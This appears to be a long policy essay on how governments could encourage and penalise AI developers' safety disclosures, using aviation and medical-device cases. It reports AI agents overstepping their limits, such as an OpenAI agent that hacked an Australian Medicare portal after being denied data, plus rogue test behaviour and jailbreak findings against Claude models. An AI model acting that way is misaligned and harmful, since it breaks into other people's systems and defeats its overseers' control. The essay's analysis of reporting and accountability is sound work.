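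American cybersecurity law offers a possible model for protecting AI developers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for compulsory incident reports from companies such as power suppliers and hospitals. It generally bars federal, state and local governments from regulating or punishing a company on the basis of information they obtained only through such a report. Officials can still act on what they learn about the incident from another source. A similar AI law would, like the Danish reform, require developers to report and protect those who comply. It would stop an agency such as the FTC from building a case on a test result that a developer had sent to CAISI, but the agency could still investigate customers' complaints.

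The detail that lets other developers learn from an incident report can also help a plaintiff's lawyer. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the detailed records in a report on an AI agent may also serve audits, liability claims and court proceedings. Protection against regulators alone would leave the risk of lawsuits in D, and Congress would have to decide whether people harmed by a model should lose access to the evidence. It could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs available, so that victims would be no worse off than if nobody had reported.

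### A pilot's slip and a company's decision

The main objection to borrowing from aviation is that a company chooses to release a model, whereas a pilot who misreads an altitude does so by accident. The pilot also gains nothing from the mistake and shares the danger, while the company earns money from the release and most of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people. Forgiving accidents does little to weaken deterrence because nobody plans them, but forgiving a commercial decision could encourage companies to make more like it.

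This is a good argument against protecting release decisions, but much of what developers might report is closer to an honest mistake. An engineer may accidentally leave a test environment connected to the internet, so that an agent under evaluation can reach other people's systems. A committee modeled on ASAP's, with members from management, staff and a government testing body, could handle such a case well. The engineer would have good reason to report the mistake quickly, and the company would have to show that it had fixed the problem.

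Measuring a dangerous capability is neither a mistake nor an offence, and punishing a company for it would only lead the company to test less. A law could protect a developer from punishment for a result it reports within a day or so of finding it, but still hold it accountable if it then releases the model without dealing with the problem.

Even this line depends on rules that barely exist in the United States. The FAA defines intentional conduct as a deliberate act that the company knows is contrary to a regulation or statute, or is otherwise prohibited. Airlines can look up what the regulations require, but federal law sets no standard for how well an AI model's safeguards must work, so a developer that knowingly released a model with a weak safeguard might not have broken any rule. An exclusion copied from the FAA would therefore apply to almost no developers. Congress would have to write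 at least a minimal standard before it could decide which violations to leave unpunished.

NASA's role would be difficult to copy as well. So few companies build frontier models that removing names from reports would do little to hide who sent them. Whoever receives the reports also needs some independence from those who can punish the reporter. CAISI cannot punish anyone, but no other agencies are known to have made it a promise like the one the FAA gave NASA, so a company would have to trust the whole administration and not only the testers.

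Finally, fines may be a small part of what an AI developer fears. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost Anthropic about two and a half weeks of sales of its best public model, without any fine. The FAA has never promised to let an unsafe aircraft fly because its operator was honest, and no government should promise the equivalent for an AI model. A government could instead promise a reporting company that any restriction would cover only the reported fault and have an end date. That would reduce D without requiring officials to leave a dangerous model in use.

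## Penalties for late, incomplete or misleading disclosure

The FAA forgives many mistakes that people report to it, but not false reports. Other safety regulators make a similar distinction. A government can penalise a company for a hazard, such as an unsafe aircraft or an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems, and separately for what the company told officials, customers or investors about that hazard. Southwest Airlines paid its fine for the hazard, because it kept flying the aircraft after disclosing that it had missed inspections.

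### How a voluntary statement can break the law

Anthropic was not obliged to brief officials about Mythos, but lying in the briefing would have been a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, on a matter within its jurisdiction, can go to prison for up to five years. Honest mistakes are not an offence, but the law applies even if the speaker is not under oath and has no duty to speak. A false statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if the official didn't believe it.

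U.S. law treats omissions differently from false statements. David Safavian, a federal official, asked his agency's ethics office whether he could join a lobbyist on a golf trip, and prosecutors said he concealed the lobbyist's interest in the agency's business. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit threw out his concealment convictions. It held that a person who voluntarily asks for advice has no general duty to reveal every relevant fact, and that a duty to disclose has to come from something like a statute, a regulation or a government form. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements.

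Suppose the developer in the earlier example tells CAISI that its safeguard failed in 3 of 100 attempts but leaves out a second test in which it failed in 30 of 100. Under the reasoning in *Safavian*, the omission alone would probably not be a crime. If the developer added that 3% was the worst result its testers had seen, it would be lying. A testing agreement might also create a duty to report both results.

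Customers have broader protection than officials. The FTC can act against a company whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Investors can sue over false statements and half-truths, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, which also covers shares in private companies.

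A company may also think it is volunteering information that a law already requires. A developer that tells CAISI about a critical safety incident must still report it to California within 15 days under SB 53. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

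### Philips and the complaints it kept

Philips, a Dutch health technology company, sold millions of breathing machines, mostly for sleep apnoea, that contained foam to muffle the motor. The foam could break down, and patients might then inhale particles or chemicals. The company's American subsidiary began a recall in June 2021, seven weeks after Philips told investors about the problem.

ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints about the machines over 11 years. According to the FDA, the company filed only 30 reports linked to foam breakdown between 2011 and April 2021. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Philips said it had assessed the complaints case by case. The rule does let the manufacturer judge whether a malfunction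 must be reported, although the manufacturer has the most to lose from reporting it.

The FDA then found that Philips was not doing enough to tell patients about the recall. In March 2022 the agency ordered the company, under section 518(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, to notify them within 45 days. The order covered only communication, since Philips had already recalled the machines.

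In April 2024 a federal court approved a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement between Philips and the government. The decree stopped Philips from selling most new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until it met the FDA's requirements, and made it complete the repairs and replacements under outside supervision. The government's civil case was based mainly on violations of manufacturing quality rules. Later that month Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle patients' injury claims, without admitting that its machines had hurt anyone.

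The danger posed by the foam is still disputed. Philips published tests suggesting that serious harm was unlikely, and the FDA replied that the testing was inadequate. Earlier reports would have been useful either way, because the FDA could have pressed for those tests years before millions of patients had to choose between a suspect machine and untreated apnoea.

### Boeing and the software it did not explain

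In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what two Boeing technical pilots had told the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, not the software's design.

An FAA group had to decide how much training pilots would need for the 737 MAX, and Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator sessions. The group believed that MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, operated only in rare, high-speed conditions, which had once been true. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX learned that MCAS now worked at low speeds too. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that the two men then kept the change from the FAA. The group's final report and the airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS.

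The alleged crime was failing to correct a statement that was innocent when made but had since become false. An AI developer could end up in a similar position if it gives officials safeguard test results and then retrains the model before release.

Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, which matched the government's estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

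In May 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million. The judge dismissed the charge that November, which left Boeing without a conviction for the conspiracy it had admitted. He said he did not think the agreement held Boeing properly to account. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal.

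In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle a separate Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the charge. About a month after the Lion Air crash, and shortly before FAA engineers completed their estimate of future MAX accidents, Boeing had published a statement vouching for the aircraft's safety. The statement did not mention that Boeing's own reviewers had identified MCAS as a safety issue that needed fixing.

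### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had planned to rely on the video instead of explaining what it showed, and that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

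Federal road safety officials already required written crash reports from companies testing driverless cars, and Cruise's reports left out the dragging as well. This was a mandatory disclosure, and the penalties followed from that:

- California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the danger and the company's misrepresentation.
- The state's utilities commission settled for $112,500.
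- The federal road safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required closer reporting.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Because the suspension rested on two grounds, nobody can say how much of it Cruise would have avoided by describing the dragging on the first day. But a human driver had caused the initial collision, and a software update could address the pullover, so Cruise would have had a reasonable case for a shorter suspension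 if it had been candid.

### What a half-truth should cost

Cruise chose an incomplete account over silence, so the earlier comparison between disclosure and silence needs a third option. Suppose a full account would cost a company 20 and a partial one only 5. If the missing part comes out with probability r, the company pays a further penalty, M. The partial account is the cheaper choice unless:

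r × M > 15

M has to exceed 37.5 if r is 0.4, and 150 if r is 0.1. A reassuring account may also lower r, because officials who think they know what happened stop looking, and this is a good reason to punish a half-truth more severely than silence. A fine equal to what the company saved, like Boeing's in 2021, deters only companies that are certain to get caught. Boeing's deterrent came from everything else it had to pay.

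Raising M can discourage voluntary disclosure, though, because a developer that tells CAISI nothing about a test cannot make a false statement about it. If every early error could lead to a prosecution, the company's lawyers would tell it to wait, or to send something too vague to be wrong. Penalties would be better aimed at a company that knows its account is false, or learns that it has become false and doesn't correct it. The FAA's programme for airlines allows for early uncertainty by taking a quick notice first and the full report later. An AI scheme could do the same, and treat the first notice as provisional.

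### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows how little a late report can cost when no duty applies. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents that the government later tabled in parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out, allow a fairly exact chronology:

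| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
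| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has heard of it | 92 |

OpenAI knew of the incident for at least 29 days before it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, describing the matter as a security vulnerability. The email said that an OpenAI model had found a way in and read internal files, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The disclosure was late and badly addressed, but the tabled text doesn't show that it was false. It also did not cover everything OpenAI's agents had done in Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the company later described activity involving a Victorian health reporting system and two New South Wales services, one of which it added only in an expanded statement.

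The government lost another nine days. OpenAI is partly to blame for its choice of inbox, but the agency's staff also took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

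No Australian authority is known to have found that OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, goes further, stating that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, but that isn't a ruling that the intrusion was lawful.

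On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings the government did not release. He said they included mandatory reporting, but the review asked the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties.

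A deadline like California's 15 days, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. It would not have shortened the longest part of the delay, the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. A law that counts the deadline only from discovery gives a company little reason to search its logs, so the Australian bill would also need a duty to monitor agents during tests.

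### Two American inquiries

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the probe in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an ABC report, describes an investigation into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

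In mid-October the FTC made its inquiry compulsory for two of the companies by issuing civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers past incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

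The demand for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. That would be a deception case, based on the companies' statements. An unfairness case would concern the hazard itself, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The known break-ins mostly affected other organisations' systems, so deception may be easier to prove if a company overstated its safeguards. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order.

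*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC confirmed the probe without saying whether it had found any violation. A subpoena asks for evidence and does not establish wrongdoing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they direct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking. He also helps to lead the White House force that told companies to report their incidents, so a company that complied was reporting to one of its investigators. In October, eight state attorneys general filed a separate consumer protection lawsuit against OpenAI, which also consists of allegations (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

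The Senate inquiry concerns what OpenAI knew during the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. He called it "reckless" to continue the tests after detecting rogue behaviour. But METR, the research organisation whose assessment he cited, had not determined when OpenAI became aware of that behaviour, so his central accusation is still unproven. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), METR mainly examined a single week of activity and did not review how OpenAI investigated it.

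CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model involved. OpenAI replied that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) that House members had earlier asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and that OpenAI supplied only some of them, a week late.

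A senator's letter does not compel a reply and a subcommittee cannot fine anyone, so OpenAI could decline to answer and risk only a subpoena and bad publicity. If it does answer, a deliberate lie would be a crime even in a voluntary reply, because the federal law on false statements also applies to authorised congressional investigations.

### The European Commission's requests

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it used them that month to request information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026)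 reported them on 26 August, so Mätzler's date fits better.

Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, while others covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the widely reported figure of more than 30 companies refers to the copyright requests, and the Commission has not named the developers that received the safety questions.

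The AI Office headed these documents "Simple request for information", a label that in a parallel part of the Act means a company may choose not to reply. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for ignoring a request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer, even if its model turned out to be safe.

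The EU's requests for information come before any formal investigation, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the news site Arab48, stresses that the requests do not establish a violation or impose a penalty.

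Compulsory requests like these also give developers a reason to make their earlier voluntary disclosures complete. A developer that gives CAISI only its favorable test results may later have to give Brussels or the FTC the full set. The agencies might never compare the two accounts, but the developer can't rely on that.

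## When the government knows and does not act

Penalizing incomplete reports helps only if officials would act on complete ones. In some of the best-documented failures in aviation and medical device safety, the regulator had the important facts, sometimes for years, and changed nothing.

When a government does not act on a test result, outsiders usually cannot tell why. Officials may have weighed the danger and decided not to intervene, nobody may have analysed the report, or the office that understood the finding may have had no power to act on it. More analysts would help if reports are going unanalysed, but would do little if nobody is required to respond to the office's warnings.

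A short file would usually be enough to tell the explanations apart:

| What happened | What the file would contain | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decided to leave the product alone | An estimate of the danger, the options, the reasons, the name of the person who decided and a date for looking again | Nothing |
| Nobody analysed the report | The date it arrived | Any assessment of it |
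| The office could not act | An assessment, and perhaps a note passing it on | A reply from someone with the power to act |

The FAA had such an estimate in writing when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, so investigators could see that officials had made a decision and could judge it. Other cases have much less documentation.

### Guidant's heart defibrillators

Guidant, an American company, made implanted defibrillators, which detect deadly heart rhythms and shock the heart back to normal. Some units of one model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit when they tried to deliver a shock. Guidant did not tell doctors about this for more than three years, according to *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) in the New York Times.

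The FDA knew before most doctors that some of Guidant's implanted heart defibrillators were short-circuiting. Manufacturers must send the agency an annual report on each model, and the one Guidant filed in February 2005 showed the problem (Meier, 2005, *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices*). The data suggested that about one Prizm 2 defibrillator was failing every month, according to the blog post *How the FDA Sat On Data About Failures* (2005). In March, a college student with a flawed device died of cardiac arrest.

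The Times published the story on 24 May. Medical Device Daily (2005) reported that Guidant confirmed one death and 26 other failures, and said it had issued a letter to doctors, dated the day before the story, describing "a rare failure". On 17 June, Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices of three models at the FDA's urging.

The FDA's policy was to review annual reports within 90 days, but Meier could not establish when its staff had read this one or what they had concluded. They may have judged one failure a month tolerable, or they may not have opened the report. Even a prompt review might not have saved the student, who died weeks after the report arrived. But a review on the last permitted day would have come in May, about when the newspaper reported the failures.

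Nobody outside the FDA could have done that work from the same data. *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* (Meier, 2005) reported that the annual reports held far more detail about safety and performance than companies routinely gave doctors, and Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency why it did not publish them. In August the FDA refused a Freedom of Information Act request from the Times for Guidant's reports, calling the data a trade secret (Meier, 2005, *F.D.A. Will Not Release Some Data on Heart Devices*). Calling a count of failures a trade secret is a stretch, because doctors could have used it to help choose a defibrillator and rivals could have learned very little from it about how to build one.

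In 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to making a materially false statement in a required submission about the Prizm 2, and to not telling the FDA about a correction to another model, the Contak Renewal, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Guidant pleads guilty for not reporting defibrillator safety problems to FDA*. The criminal case covered 20,146 devices. Victims objected to the plea deal, and prosecutors answered that the laws they had used did not call for restitution, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). The judge rejected the first version of the deal, which had no probation. He later sentenced Guidant to pay more than $296 million and spend three years under federal probation office supervision, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced*. Because the charges concerned the company's conduct, the case never had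 to establish what the FDA did with the February report.

### Device injuries outside the public database

Guidant's data was in a report about one product, but for about two decades the FDA also let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions in bulk, through a scheme called alternative summary reporting. The law required companies to report these events, but the FDA granted exemptions for devices whose risks it considered well known. A company with an exemption could send a periodic spreadsheet instead of describing each event separately. Deaths still needed individual reports.

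The scheme had a sensible reason. Reviewers learn little from repeated, near-identical reports of a familiar fault, and reading them leaves less time for unfamiliar ones. But the summaries did not go into the FDA's public database, where doctors and researchers look for problems with devices. Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit news service, revealed the scale of the practice in March 2019. It reported that in 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while companies sent the FDA nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports under the exemption. A surgeon who checked the database after a stapler misfired that year would have concluded that misfires were very rare.

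The FDA ended the programme within months and released the old summaries, more than 5 million reports going back to 1999. That spring it had counted around 41,000 reports about internal staplers since 2011. Adding the summaries and slightly extending the period brought the total to roughly 110,000. In 2021 the FDA moved these staplers out of its lowest-risk class and began requiring a review before sale. It had already started to look at staplers when the story appeared, so the publicity may have sped up the change without causing it.

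FDA officials decided that a risk was too familiar to need individual reports, without deciding that it was acceptable. But a familiar risk can grow. An AI testing body could make the same mistake with jailbreaks. If every model has some, staff may start logging them in batches and could easily miss a sharp rise in the number or seriousness of one kind.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

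The NTSB reviewed the records and found that the airport handled 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 instances, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The larger number is less alarming than it looks. It amounts to about one flight in 62, and many of these encounters broke no rule, because controllers may let pilots keep clear of each other by sight. An analyst who saw only that figure could reasonably have decided it was no cause for concern. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month at a single airport, are much harder to dismiss.

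Voluntary reports had also pointed to the problem. The NTSB combined them with the FAA's own data for 2011 to 2024 and found that, at least once a month, a nearby helicopter had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which orders the pilots to climb or descend. People had filed these reports, some of them under the penalty protection that the FAA had spent decades refining, but the FAA did not move the route.

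In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a landing path, for not regularly reviewing its helicopter routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also criticised the system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Staff at the airport's control tower had raised the danger years earlier through a helicopter working group, but they could not redraw the route, and the parts of the FAA that could did not adopt their proposals. So two of the explanations applied at once. Nobody responsible for the route had analysed the data, and the people who understood the danger had no authority to change the route.

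The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within days of the crash. In March, the NTSB called for closing the most dangerous stretch of the route whenever jets were using the nearby runway, and the FAA closed that stretch permanently the same week. The FAA made both changes so quickly that they cannot have been impossibly difficult in the years before the crash.

### What officials knew before the Fable 5 launch

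Governments also had an early but much vaguer warning about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Before the public had the model, British government testers at UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, in a brief initial testing window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) disclosed this on 9 June 2026, the day of the launch.

Neither Anthropic nor the institute has published details of the testers' progress towards a universal jailbreak, so how far they got is unknown. Other evidence in the same announcement was reassuring. Outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in return for rewards and found none. One external partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with no harmful requests. Three days later Anthropic defended the model in a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds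 to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). The statement repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but did not mention the progress towards one.

It is less clear what American officials knew. *Investor and Informant*, a Substack essay, states as fact, without citing a source, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and received no objection. Axios had published the same claim a few days earlier and attributed it to one unnamed person close to the company. That person was describing notice of the planned release, which does not show that anyone in Washington had heard about the British result.

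The administration's side partly supports the claim. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the June executive order. If so, officials almost certainly knew the launch was coming. They were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos, according to a Washington Post report discussed in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which is relevant because the story is about an Amazon tip.

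Both sides agree that officials knew of the release, but they drew opposite conclusions from the lack of an objection. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes how officials later accused Anthropic of going ahead without waiting for the clearinghouse planned under the order. On 9 June the order was a week old, and the Treasury had until early July to set it up. The clearinghouse's listed jobs concerned software flaws and did not include approving models. The framework for testing models was still two months away, so Anthropic had no test to pass. A short letter telling the company either that officials had no objection or that they had not finished their review would have prevented most of this argument.

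Without such a letter, all three explanations for the government's silence remain possible. Officials might have judged the safeguards good enough, which would fit CAISI's reported praise for them. They might have received Anthropic's notices without reading them closely. Or CAISI might have had doubts but no means of stopping the launch. It had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so its reports could not show which explanation was right.

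Amazon's finding, by contrast, led to both models being taken offline within about a day, although by Anthropic's account it was a narrow bypass that weaker models could match. No government is known to have responded to UK AISI's progress towards something potentially much worse. Part of the explanation may be technical, since Amazon had a working demonstration and UK AISI, as far as anyone has disclosed, had only a promising start. But access to senior officials probably mattered too, and a government that responds to access will sometimes act on the wrong finding. Amazon's chief executive spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos closely because large American banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). UK AISI's result appeared in one sentence of a long product announcement.

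The British testers had less opportunity to repeat the exercise that autumn. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.1, before its release in September. The institute can still examine a model after release, but its findings then come too late to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

### Other private test results

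Few other AI cases are documented well enough to classify. The fullest account of what officials did in response to Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, the company they were investigating. Anthropic describes a joint review of the evidence but doesn't identify who in government assessed the finding or what they concluded before the controls took effect. The government has not published its own account.

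OpenAI also reported that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company fixed them within a day. That is a good result, but it doesn't show what the government did with its finding.

The NSA's test of Mythos on classified systems is the reverse case, with a striking result but no known follow-up. Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* relays a stronger, unconfirmed version of Senator Mark Warner's account, in which the model, identified as Mythos 5, penetrated the systems rather than just finding flaws in them. If either version is even roughly right, the NSA needed to repair those systems quickly, and it may have done so at once. Secrecy about the flaws is easy to justify, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the NSA fixed them promptly or at all.

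### What 24 countries have in place

A wider survey of 24 countries suggests that governments notice dangers more easily than they deal with them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Their team scored each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and counted how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each indicator.

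| Arrangement | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring signals of risk | 16 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing what happened | Around 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment | 5 |

If 16 countries can monitor for risks and only about ten have a settled way to respond, at least six or so can detect a problem but have no reliable plan for it. The most serious gap may be in the last row, where only five countries had stable arrangements for the kind of control that a dangerous test result might call for. In most of the others, even a well-analysed finding could therefore end up with an office that cannot use it.

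The scores measure published arrangements and don't record how any government handled an actual incident or a confidential test result. A country could therefore score well while habitually ignoring reports, or badly while quietly dealing with every one. The researchers also warn against reading the results as a ranking, and they excluded military uses of AI. The contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments see their readiness, though the low scores for incident reporting do little to make anyone look good.

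### When doing nothing is right

Officials have legitimate reasons not to restrict a product. Early evidence is often weak, many alarms are false, and restrictions also harm some people.

Guidant's executives defended their silence by arguing that doctors who knew about the flaw might have replaced devices that would never have failed, in surgery that carries its own risks. The argument had some merit. In 2006 two Canadian cardiologists, Gould and Krahn, reported on 533 patients who had defibrillators replaced because of safety notices from several makers. Thirty-one of them needed another operation because of complications, and two died. By comparison, Guidant's recalled devices had 12 short circuits a year among at most 29,000 devices, or at least one in about 2,400 each year. For a patient who seldom needed a shock, keeping the suspect device could well have been safer than replacing it.

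But the argument applies only to devices already implanted. In January 2005, Guidant had drafted a letter to doctors that disclosed an electrical flaw in two models and said the company had pulled back all units not yet implanted. It never sent the letter, and patients apparently went on receiving the devices, according to Kensik (2006). Choosing a different device for a new patient would have required no extra surgery. The risk of replacement also doesn't justify keeping the facts from doctors, who were best placed to weigh that risk for each patient.

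The general case for restraint can be put as a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that a reported danger is real, H the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and C the cost of the restriction. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

Suppose a two-week pause on an AI model would cost $50 million and might prevent $5 billion in harm. Officials should order the pause if the chance of that harm without a pause is above 1%. If they think the chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is $25 million, less than the pause would cost, and they are right not to order it.

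That conclusion changes once they can investigate. If a quick $1 million test always revealed whether the danger was real, officials would pause the model only in the 0.5% of cases where it was. The expected cost of pauses would fall to $250,000, and the total to $1.25 million. Even a test that missed half of all real dangers would bring the total to about $13.6 million, well below $25 million. Even when weak evidence is a good reason not to restrict a product, it is rarely a reason not to investigate the report.

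The calculations assume that the test is fast and that someone has a rough idea of H, and both assumptions may be wrong for a new AI capability. An agency also can't investigate every report when it receives thousands, which is why the FDA created its summaries. But there are few frontier AI developers, and serious findings about unreleased models probably number in the dozens each year. A testing body with CAISI's small budget would struggle to investigate each one thoroughly, but it could read and rate them all.

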